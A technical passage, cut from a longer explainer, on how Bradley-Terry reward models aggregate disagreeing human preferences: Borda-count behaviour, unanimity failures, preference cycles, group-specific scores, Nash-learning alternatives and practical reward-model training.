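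A beats each rival by 3 to 2, but B has the most total wins, with 7 against 6 for A and 2 for C. The fitted scores are 0.62 for B, 0.31 for A and −0.93 for C, so the model gives B a 58% chance of beating A, although 60% of the people prefer A to B. There is no cycle, and every pair has five answers. But the low-noise condition from the previous section fails, because the net vote for A over C is 1, while the net votes for A over B and for B over C add up to 6.

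Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) proved the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, restate it. Let D(y) be the probability that the developer samples response y for a given prompt, and let p(y, y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The *Borda count* of y is its average share of wins against a randomly sampled opponent:

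$$\text{Borda}(y) = \sum_{y'} D(y')\,p(y, y')$$

With unlimited data, the best Bradley-Terry scores put the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. This follows because the best scores s balance expected and actual wins, as in the five-candidate fit:

$$\sum_{y'} D(y')\,\sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big) = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of s(y) for every response, so a higher Borda count requires a higher score.

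The argument works only if the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from D, so that every response faces the same mix of opponents. If the developer never compared B with C, A would win 60% of its comparisons, B and C would each win 40% of theirs, and the model would put A first. The model must also be flexible enough to give each response its own best score.

Even with independent sampling, the winner depends on D. If A and B are equally common, A overtakes B once C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses. A language model that wrote C less often would therefore change the order of A and B even if everyone's preferences stayed the same.

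One argument for putting A first is that three out of five users would want A if they saw only A and B. It seems odd that a third response, which everyone ranks below B, should reverse that result. Letting C affect the order of A and B also makes the ranking easy to manipulate, because adding poor responses like C to the data helps B.

The case for B is that nobody ranks it last and its average position is 1.6, compared with 1.8 for A. The two people who prefer B to A also place C between them, which suggests a strong preference, while the other three rank A and B next to each other. This is only a guess, because rankings don't record strength. B is the better compromise if the three barely prefer A and the two find it unacceptable, but A is better if the three care a great deal and the two hardly care at all.

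### Strength of preference

Shirali and colleagues would settle such cases by strength. They assume that each group of users has its own reward function and answers comparisons according to the Bradley-Terry model, and they argue that a single language model for everyone should aim for the highest average reward. In one of their examples, three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths:

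| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, because they win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the other two. The margin is tiny, but with enough data the fitted scores would put them first.

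In another of their examples, raising one response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They found similar effects in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. They treated the four possible answers as candidates. With uniform sampling, the Borda count ranked first an answer that was only the second or third choice of each political group, while the estimated average reward was highest for "not at all likely". A moderate change in the sampling changed the Borda winner.

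Averaging rewards requires comparing strength of preference between people, but the Bradley-Terry model infers strength from how consistently each person answers. Someone who answers carefully gets larger reward gaps than a distracted person with equally strong preferences, and so has more influence on the average.

Anonymous answers aren't enough to determine the average reward gap between two responses. Suppose people split evenly between them. If nobody has a preference, the average gap is zero. But if a quarter of people would choose the first response 95% of the time and the rest would choose it 35% of the time, the split is still even and the average gap is 0.27 in favour of the first response.

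Lin and Brown (2026) prove in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the pooled model ranks everything as that group does. With three responses, any share above two thirds is enough. In the five-voter example, the people who prefer A supply only 60% of the comparisons, but at 70% A would come first. Because the share is measured in comparisons, not people, a few prolific annotators can have as much influence as a large group.

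Lin and Brown trained reward models on simulated robot tasks in which the majority contributed ten times as much data as the others. The models overvalued the majority's preferred behaviour, such as a particular running speed. They still scored safe behaviour, which everyone preferred, above unsafe behaviour.

### A cycle with two-thirds majorities

Unlike the majorities in the five-voter example, which form an order, those of Ann, Ben and Cleo, each two votes to one, form a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with the same majorities to examine what happens when a reward model gets better features.

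The log-odds around this cycle add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, but log-odds computed from scores always add up to zero around a cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best scores are again equal, so the model predicts 50% where the true share is 67%. Its average log loss is 0.6931 per comparison, compared with 0.6365 for a model that predicts the true shares. By the closest-fit theorem of Pukdee and colleagues, this difference of about 0.057 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) remains however much data is collected.

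Dong and colleagues then give the three responses two yes-or-no features, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third responses the same score because it can't distinguish them. When it averages over responses that look alike, every comparison appears to be an even split and the cycle disappears. But the model predicts 50% where the true share is 67%, so it still loses 0.057 nats. With both features, it can distinguish all three responses, and the same loss comes entirely from the cycle.

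In general, the loss above the unavoidable minimum splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)}_{\text{embedding loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D\big(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta f)\big)}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, p̄ is the true share of people who prefer one response to another, p̃ is the average of that share over pairs that the features don't distinguish, and Δf is the difference in scores. The *embedding loss* measures the information lost by treating different responses as the same. The *agreement cost* measures how far the remaining preferences are from any that scores could produce.

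Dong and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on simulated annotators and on three real datasets: joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgments of chatbot answers. As they added feature dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they argue that richer features can make a reward model worse.

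This conclusion is too strong. A model can ignore extra features and return the same scores, so with exact fitting, adding features can't raise the total loss on the same data. In the three-response example, the loss stays at 0.057. The intermediate minimum must therefore come from how the researchers obtained the scores, not from the cycles alone. Their decomposition is still useful for deciding where to spend effort. If most of the remaining loss is agreement cost, a larger model won't reduce that part.

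### Reversing a unanimous preference

Any scores fitted to a cycle must contradict at least one person's preferences. More surprisingly, fitted scores can contradict a preference that everyone shares. This violates a requirement from voting theory called *Pareto optimality*, or unanimity, which says that if everyone prefers one candidate to another, the ranking must place that candidate higher. A second requirement, *pairwise majority consistency*, says that if the majority preferences form an order, the ranking must follow it. The five-voter example violates this second requirement, because the majority order is A, B, C and the fitted order is B, A, C.

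Bradley-Terry fitting satisfies unanimity when the conditions for the Borda result hold. If everyone prefers y to y′, y beats every other candidate at least as often as y′ does, so it has the higher Borda count. Ge and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee does not hold for linear reward models, which score candidates by a weighted sum of features. Their result covers the Bradley-Terry loss and other standard convex losses.

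Rawat gives a numerical version of their construction. For 60% of people, a response's value is the sum of its two features. For the other 40%, the value is the negative of the first feature. Everyone compares every pair, and the last column shows the scores from a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

| Response | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
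| a′ | 1.99, 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.54 |
| b | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| b′ | 0.99, 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.28 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Both groups prefer c′ to c, but the fitted weights are about 0.26 and 0.02, so c′ gets the lower score. The groups disagree about every other pair, and the comparisons between responses with very different features largely determine the weights. Since c and c′ are almost identical, putting them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss.

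Even a gap of 0.002 matters, because the error in a linear model grows with the distance between the responses being compared. Both groups value a response with features −1 and 2 one point above c, but the same weights score it about 0.2 below c. A language model trained on this reward would learn to avoid responses that everyone would like.

### Attempts to restore unanimity

Making the reward model more flexible doesn't guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree and, with suitable limits on the size of the weights, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. The counterexamples grow with the model, however. For polynomials of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112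 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that deeper networks and transformers of fixed size can fail in the same way.

Hollender and Kraiczy had more success with changing the data. In a linear model, each comparison enters the loss through the difference between the two responses' features, and longer differences have more influence. They prove that linear models satisfy unanimity if all the differences have the same length and point equally often in every direction, provided that at least two voters want different things. If the lengths vary, unanimity can fail even when the directions are uniform.

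A developer can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the six-response example, this alone raises c′ above c, because the comparison between them then counts as much as any other. Equalising the directions is harder because embeddings often have thousands of dimensions. It may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighting that enforces both requirements, but the November 2026 version of Hollender and Kraiczy's paper claims only unanimity in this idealised setting. Majority consistency still fails. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here, because with two groups the reward would have to switch from one group's preferences to the other's as soon as the second group's share passed 50%. They are mainly interested in training where the "voters"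 are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Unanimity is more useful there than among many people, who rarely all agree.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead write the requirements into the optimisation as constraints. (They also found a wrong value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, but say that the result survives the correction.) Each response a, with features x_a, gets the score θ·x_a + ε_a, where θ is the vector of shared weights and ε_a is an adjustment for that response alone. A linear program then finds the smallest total adjustment that satisfies

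$$\theta\cdot(x_a - x_b) + \varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b \;\ge\; \eta$$

for every pair in which everyone or a majority prefers a to b. The constant η is a small required gap. If the majority preferences contain cycles, the method first drops enough of them to break every cycle, but it never drops a unanimous one.

The adjustments apply only to the responses in the training data. To score new responses, a developer has to use the weights alone, which loses the guarantee. A second version of the program therefore also penalises comparisons that the weights get wrong without help from the adjustments. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on data in which groups of five people ranked four machine-written statements on a topic. Each run used 500 topics:

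| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Linear program, weights alone | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The reversal counts come from the same comparisons used for fitting, and a model with 768 features is flexible enough to fit 2,000 statements closely. The counts therefore show that some weights satisfy nearly every majority and that Bradley-Terry fitting doesn't find them, but they don't show whether the program ranks new statements any better.

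Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that the failures matter less in ordinary datasets. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, Bradley-Terry training satisfies majority consistency when a single person labels each comparison. That person's label is then the majority for the pair. If the labels cover every pair and form no cycle, ranking items by their number of wins reproduces every label.

Most reward-model datasets have one label per pair, but the guarantee covers only those labels, not the wider group of people. Suppose a randomly chosen voter judges each pair in the five-voter example. The labels then have a 36% chance of matching the majority order A, B, C, a 40% chance of putting B first, and a 24% chance of forming a cycle.

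When several people have judged each pair, Xiao and colleagues change the loss so that only the majority's choice counts, as Nasipuri and colleagues describe. A vote of 3 to 2 then has the same effect as 5 to 0. This ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat (the Copeland rule) and puts A first. Ge and colleagues use the same rule in their fix, but they allow only orders that a linear model can produce and that respect unanimity. Both methods depend on the majority for each pair, so they require more than one answer per pair.

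### Telling disagreement from noise

Before choosing a voting rule, a developer needs to know how much people really disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous answers can't show this if people have to pick one of the two responses. For example, an even split is compatible with three very different populations:

| Population | When the same person answers twice | When people may decline to choose | Sensible reaction |
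|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | The answers differ half the time | Everyone chooses | Average out the noise |
| Half firmly prefer each response | The answers never differ | Everyone chooses | Fit separate scores |
| Nobody has a preference | The answers differ half the time | Everyone declines | Record a tie or ask a better question |

Asking people the same question more than once separates lasting disagreement from the other two cases, and letting them decline to answer reveals the missing preferences. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by taking how often two people disagree and subtracting how often one person gives two different answers. For example, if 60% of people choose the first response, two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time. If people who answer twice contradict themselves 18% of the time, lasting differences between people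 account for the other 30 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that a person's two answers to the same question are linked only by their underlying preference. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, which makes lasting disagreement look larger than it is. Repeated questions should therefore come days later, mixed in with other questions.

The method needs a lot of data for each pair. Its guarantee requires about 15,000 repeats to classify one comparison correctly with 95% confidence when the true values lie 0.1 from the cut-offs. The method was tested only in simulations, where it reliably chose the right reaction with 512 ordinary answers, at most 64 repeats, and at most 64 answers with an option to decline. Even that is too many for each pair in a large dataset. A developer could instead spread the repeats over many pairs to estimate the average disagreement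 for a category of prompts, such as medical questions or jokes.

### Scores for each person or group

Recording an anonymous but stable identifier with each answer costs little and makes several remedies possible. A developer can give every annotator the same total weight, so that the most prolific don't dominate. The identifiers also make it possible to fit separate scores. One option is to give each person or group a shared score plus a personal deviation, with a penalty on the deviations:

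$$f_g(x,y) = f(x,y) + u_g(x,y)$$

Here g is the person or group, f is the shared score, and u_g is the deviation from it. The penalty keeps groups with few comparisons close to the shared score. In the five-voter example, one set of scores can rank the responses A, B, C, and the other can rank them B, C, A. Together, the two sets match all 15 answers.

Shirali and colleagues show that even a little information about who gave each answer helps. If each answer comes with one other answer from the same person, a developer can partly correct direct preference optimization towards the average reward. If every group answers every question, a different loss leads to the best language model for the average reward, but it uses only the comparisons on which all the groups agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss that trains the language model directly can use the other comparisons and still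 find the best model. Training a separate reward model for each group uses the other comparisons too, but takes more computation and storage.

If the developer doesn't know the groups, a *mixture model* can estimate them. It assumes each person belongs to one of several hidden groups. A common fitting method alternates between estimating each person's group from their answers and refitting each group's scores. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) describes a mixture model for rankings and ratings that also estimates the number and size of the groups and how strongly their members agree. The paper applies the model to data including a survey in which Japanese adults rated and ranked types of sushi.

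Pairwise answers alone may not identify the groups. Suppose each person compares only one pair from A, B and C, and the answers for every pair split evenly. Half the people could rank the items ABC and the other half CBA. The two rankings could also be ACB and BCA, or BAC and CAB. All three populations would produce the same data, as would people who choose at random, so collecting single answers from more people doesn't help.

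Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a general result of this kind and conclude that identifying the groups requires rankings of at least three responses. In this example, several answers from the same identified person work just as well, because if everyone answers all three questions, each population produces only its own two orders. In a typical reward-model dataset, however, annotators rarely see the same response in more than one comparison. The model has to infer the groups from patterns across prompts, such as one annotator's steady preference for short answers, and the result depends on features that capture them.

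If every user must receive the same response, a developer with separate scores for each group must still choose a voting rule. One way to protect minorities is to choose the response whose lowest group score is highest. In the five-voter example, this seems to favour B, which nobody ranks last. But comparisons determine each group's scores only up to an added constant, and adding 10 to all of one group's scores can change which group appears worst off without changing anyone's preferences. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group must therefore first set a common reference point, such as a score of zero for the same standard response in every group.

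## Deciding whether one score per candidate is enough

Separate scores for each group aren't enough if everyone must receive the same response, or if a cycle remains within a group. A developer can then either accept the error of a single score or use a model that can represent the cycle.

### Three models that can represent a cycle

The most direct approach is to score the pair jointly. Per-pair classifiers do this for a fixed list of labels. For new responses, a single neural network g can read the prompt and both responses:

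$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(g(x,y,y') - g(x,y',y)\big)$$

Subtracting the output for the opposite order ensures that the probabilities of y beating y′ and y′ beating y add up to 1. The network can learn any probability for any pair, so it can fit any cycle. If g ignores the second response, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

The *general preference model*, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), gives each response a vector instead of a number. With two-dimensional vectors (a, b) for y and (a′, b′) for y′, the formula in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) amounts to

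$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(c\,(a'b - ab')\big)$$

where c is a constant that sets the scale. For vectors of length 1, a′b − ab′ is the sine of the angle from y′ to y, measured anticlockwise. Each response therefore beats those less than half a turn clockwise from it.

Three vectors spaced evenly around a circle reproduce the cycle 1→2→3→1. Suppose candidate 1 is (1, 0), candidate 2 is (−0.5, −0.87) and candidate 3 is (−0.5, 0.87). Then a′b − ab′ is 0.87 for 1 against 2, for 2 against 3 and for 3 against 1. With c set to 0.8, each log-odds is 0.69, so each candidate beats the next with probability ⅔, as in the votes of Ann, Ben and Cleo.

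Two dimensions can't represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth response that beats all three. The three vectors would have to lie within the half circle clockwise from the fourth, but vectors within a half circle have a consistent order and can't form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the general preference model needs at least four dimensions to represent this case. It also proves that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle that the model can't represent together with a response that beats all its members.

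A third option gives each response a distribution of scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* defines the preference as the probability that one response's random score S exceeds the other's:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \Pr\big(S(x,y) > S(x,y')\big)$$

Whether this allows cycles depends on the distributions. Independent normal distributions don't, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, but some other distributions do. Suppose response A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, with equal chances. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But independent scores can't produce a three-way cycle in which every probability exceeds about 0.62, so they can't reproduce a cycle of two-thirds majorities.

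Drawing a complete set of scores at once removes this limit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses a mixture of this kind:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sum_k \pi_k\Big[\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma\big(f_k(y) - f_k(y')\big)\Big]$$

Here π_k is the share of choices that follow the k-th set of scores f_k, and α_k is the chance of a random answer. Three equally common sets of scores, one for each of Ann, Ben and Cleo, give the two-thirds cycle if the gaps between scores are large and every α_k is zero.

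### Acting without a ranking

None of these models says which response to produce when preferences form a cycle. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. If a language model produces responses with probabilities π and a rival uses π′, the first model's win rate is

$$P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \text{ beats } y')$$

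As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists. Checking the mixture against rivals that always give the same response is enough, since any other rival's result is an average of theirs.

For the cycle with two-thirds majorities, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the three responses. The mixture's win rate, minus one half, is:

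| Rival's response | Win rate minus one half |
|---|---|
| 1 | (p₃ − p₂)/6 |
| 2 | (p₁ − p₃)/6 |
| 3 | (p₂ − p₁)/6 |

None of these can be negative, and they add up to zero, so all three must be zero. The only solution is to give each response a third of the time.

When the margins differ, the response with the most weight in the mixture may not be the one with the highest Borda count. In the earlier example, 60% of people preferred response 1 to response 2, 80% preferred 2 to 3, and 60% preferred 3 to 1. Each response's weight in the mixture is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so response 1 gets 60% and responses 2 and 3 get 20% each. The Borda count put response 2 first.

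*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the solution, which voting theorists call a *maximal lottery*, always chooses a response that beats every other if one exists, so a mixture appears only when none does. A simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) used the same pattern of rankings as the five-voter example. Reward-based training almost always produced the counterpart of B, while the lottery-based method almost always produced that of A. The lottery follows the 3-to-2 majority, but the two people who put A last receive it every time.

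In practice, training also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) started from a language model trained on example responses and used such a penalty throughout. The trained model therefore reflects the reference model as well as people's preferences.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, replace the game with repeated revision. Given a current response y, their method draws the next response y′ with probability

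$$P(y \to y') \;\propto\; \mu(y')\,e^{U(y,\,y')}$$

where μ(y′) is the reference model's probability of y′, and U is larger the more people prefer y′ to y. Repeating the step leads to a stable mixture. For the two-thirds cycle, with a uniform reference model and U equal to the share who prefer y′ minus one half, that mixture is again one third each. Their bound implies that every step cuts the distance to it to at most a sixth.

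If one score per candidate fits U exactly, the first step already gives the usual reward-based solution. If the fit is close but not exact, the Markov chain and Nash learning give almost the same result, and most of the correction for cycles happens by the second step. Koriyama and Liang support this with proofs and a simulation of 20 items, not with benchmark gains over Bradley-Terry.

They also argue that revision helps users find the response they want. A user who wants one particular response from the cycle needs three draws on average from the uniform mixture, but only two if each new response is the one that beats the last. However, showing the three responses in random order without repeats also takes two on average, so the advantage in this example could come just from not repeating a rejected response.

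### Splitting preferences into two parts

Huang and colleagues keep the single score and add a cyclic part to it. In the smallest version of their *Hybrid Reward-Cyclic* model (HRC), the log-odds that y beats y′ are, apart from fixed weights,

$$\underbrace{f(x,y) - f(x,y')}_{\text{transitive}} \;+\; \underbrace{w(x)\,(a'b - ab')}_{\text{cyclic}}$$

A shared language model computes the score f, the vectors, and the weight w(x). The weight lets the cyclic part matter more for some prompts than others. The model can now represent a response that beats every member of a cycle by giving it a high enough score. A general preference model with two extra dimensions and no limit on vector length could represent the same preferences, so the benefit must come from making them easier to learn.

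Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial data built from UltraFeedback, with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. HRC learned the pattern faster and more accurately than a four-dimensional general preference model, while a two-dimensional one failed to learn the cycle. They then trained on about 80,000 real preference pairs and tested on RewardBench 2. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the general preference model with the better average for each base model:

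| Base model and test | Bradley-Terry | General preference model | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, average | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 64.5 | 62.3 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ties | 73.5 | 71.6 | 74.5 |

The average gains over Bradley-Terry are 1.7 and 0.9 points, and mathematics scores got worse with the larger model. The improvement on ties is one more prompt out of 102. Changing design details, such as removing the limit on vector length, moved the average by up to 1.1 points, and some changes improved it.

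More fundamentally, RewardBench 2 can't show that representing cycles helps, because a single score could rank every correct response above the incorrect ones. Any real gain on it must come from something else, such as the extra parameters or a change in how the score is trained.

The gains were larger when Huang and colleagues used the preference models to train a language model. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, was 40.9% with Bradley-Terry, 42.1% with the general preference model and 46.8% with HRC. But the HRC run also used a new training schedule that emphasises the score at first. In their formula, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round, and by the third its weight is 0.42, compared with 1.58 for the score. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the schedule raised HRC's win rate by 1.75 points to 44.75%, so giving less weight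 to the cyclic part seems to have helped.

The two parts also overlap. The vectors should average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). The "cyclic" part then favours some responses over typical opponents, just as a score does, so its size doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

### How common cycles are

Most of the direct evidence on individuals comes from outside language model research, because annotators rarely compare the same response more than once. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce. Counting apparent cycles isn't enough to establish even a low rate, because with the error rate estimated earlier, a person with a perfectly consistent order would produce a cycle in about 16% of triples. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*,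 criticised an earlier study for using an index with no model of how choices vary, and reclassified its participants using models that allow for variation.

Pooled votes provide better evidence. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. Using the Hodge decomposition, Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). After correcting for noise, the best single scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison. For the two-thirds cycle, the loss is 0.057 nats (0.082 bits), about 60 times as much.

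Even this small excess may not involve a majority cycle, because preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive (*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, 2024). However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three low-ranked models in earlier Arena votes.

The noise estimate also assumes independent votes. Xing's data have about 200 votes per pair, so a correlation of less than 0.004 between votes on the same pair would be enough to raise the expected cyclic share from 2.5% to 4.2%. In *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, Luo and Liu (2026) simulated candidates of equal quality with a correlation of 0.1 between votes on the same pair. A standard Bradley-Terry test wrongly found differences in 59% of datasets, instead of the intended 5%.

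Their own test compares how much of the data the scores explain with how much they would explain if the direction of every preference were random. In the five-candidate graph, scores explain 36% of the sum of squares, less than the 50% average for random directions, so the eight arrows contain no evidence of an order. For eight related LLaMA models on Chatbot Arena, one set of scores explained 79.8%, compared with 26.4% for random directions.

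AI judges (language models that compare responses) produce cycles more often. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had judges compare the outputs of three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's choices were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions and both response orders, no cycles remained among 20 models.

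Those judges are several generations old, and newer ones are probably more consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable models produced cycles less often, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models. The correlation was −0.60 without the six models that had strong position bias.

*Multiple latent orderings* reports that, in nearly all of its tests, noise around a single ordering can't explain the choices of seven open-weight models. But its criterion is stricter than requiring no cycles. If candidate 1 beats candidate 2 in 90% of trials and 2 beats 3 in 60%, 1 must beat 3 in at least 90%. A result of 80% counts as a violation even though the order is clear. For one model, OLMo 3 7B, explaining its comparisons of city populations took the equivalent of nearly five orderings. Those comparisons have right answers, so needing several orderings doesn't necessarily mean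 that a model has several sets of values.

Theoretical results make cycles look far more common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that if at least three people's rankings are drawn at random from a broad distribution, a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. If three people rank three responses completely at random, the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or about 6%, but ten responses contain 120 triples, so a cycle among them is much more likely. Real preferences have more structure, since most people agree that a clear, correct answer beats a wrong one. Cyclical majorities are also very rare in real elections. Even when there is a cycle, it may involve only bad responses and not affect which response is best overall.

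### Costs and conditions

Choosing a response with a joint model takes many more runs. With 64 responses, a model that gives each response one score runs 64 times, while a joint model runs on each of the 2,016 pairs in both orders, or 4,032 times. Vector and distributional models also need only 64 runs, followed by arithmetic on the pairs that takes little compute.

With a pairwise model, the developer also loses the simple ranking that a single score provides. Someone can sort responses by score and read the highest-scoring ones to look for mistakes. In a pairwise model, a response may win against one rival and lose to another, so there is no single list to inspect. Turning the probabilities into a choice requires another rule, such as the Borda count or Nash learning.

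A more flexible model may also learn something the developer doesn't want. Xing shows that cyclic patterns can arise because people pay more attention to some differences than to others. Suppose A is best, B second and C worst, but people choose A over B and A over C only 60% of the time because A's advantages are hard to notice. If they choose B over C 88% of the time, Bradley-Terry ranks B first. A pairwise model preserves the majorities, and Nash learning then chooses A. But if most people overlook a serious error, the pairwise model will reproduce their mistake, and better checking would help more than a different model.

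A single score is therefore the better default for tasks with correct answers, and for datasets with one comparison per prompt, where a cycle can't be distinguished from an error. It is also adequate when cycles come mainly from an AI judge's position bias, because averaging over both orders of the answers addresses that bias directly. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, comparing every pair of models and fitting ordinary Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, even though the judge's individual choices contained cycles.

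A richer model is worth testing when many people have compared the same candidates and a cycle still appears in new data after the developer separates the results by person and type of prompt. The test should measure whether the richer model predicts new comparisons among the candidates in such cycles with lower log loss than single scores do.

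## Training and testing a reward model for a language model

Most reward models still give each response a single score. To train one, developers usually collect responses and comparisons, add a scalar output to a language model, minimise the Bradley-Terry loss and keep the version that does best on held-out pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes this process in detail for eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

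### From comparisons to scores

The responses usually come from language models. If one model is much stronger than the other, most comparisons have an obvious winner, and the reward model learns little from them about finer differences. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), which describes a Russian-language model, therefore used tournaments between models of similar strength. However, people answer closer comparisons less consistently.

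Skywork's researchers instead gathered 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources. A language model had written at least part of the text in over 99% of these pairs.

To turn a language model into a reward model, a developer replaces its final layer, which normally gives a probability for each possible next word. The new layer multiplies the model's internal representation h of the prompt and response by a list of weights w:

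$$r(x,y) = w\cdot h(x,y)$$

Training adjusts both w and the rest of the network. Let d be the preferred response's score minus the other's. As before, the log loss pushes d upwards with a force of 1 − σ(d). This force is largest for pairs that the model scores in the wrong order, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says it is largest for pairs with similar scores. When a model is otherwise good, mislabelled pairs therefore exert the most force.

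Developers usually train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, but eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained used two passes. The best number of passes depends on which test data the developer cares about. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) report in *ResponseRank* that a third pass improved results on RewardBench 2 but reduced accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset.

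### Keeping a prompt's comparisons together

For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. Each of the nine responses appears in eight pairs and so could contribute to eight separate updates, which made one pass somewhat like training on the same responses eight times.

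The researchers instead treated all the pairs from a prompt with K responses as a single batch element and averaged their losses:

$$L_x = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)} \log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

This greatly improved accuracy on held-out data. It also saved computation. The model scores each response only once, so nine responses need nine runs instead of the 72 needed to process their 36 pairs separately. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons.

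Lambert describes this grouping as typical when prompts have several responses. Skywork's data consist of separate pairs, and the same response can appear in several of them even after exact duplicates are removed. A developer training on such data can still group the pairs by prompt. For their final models, Skywork's researchers used batches of 10,240 pairs, which gave the same performance as batches of 256 with about 35% less compute.

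Some newer pipelines also compare responses during reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgment, to compare every pair of responses to a prompt. It then combines the results into rewards.

### Filtering 40 million pairs

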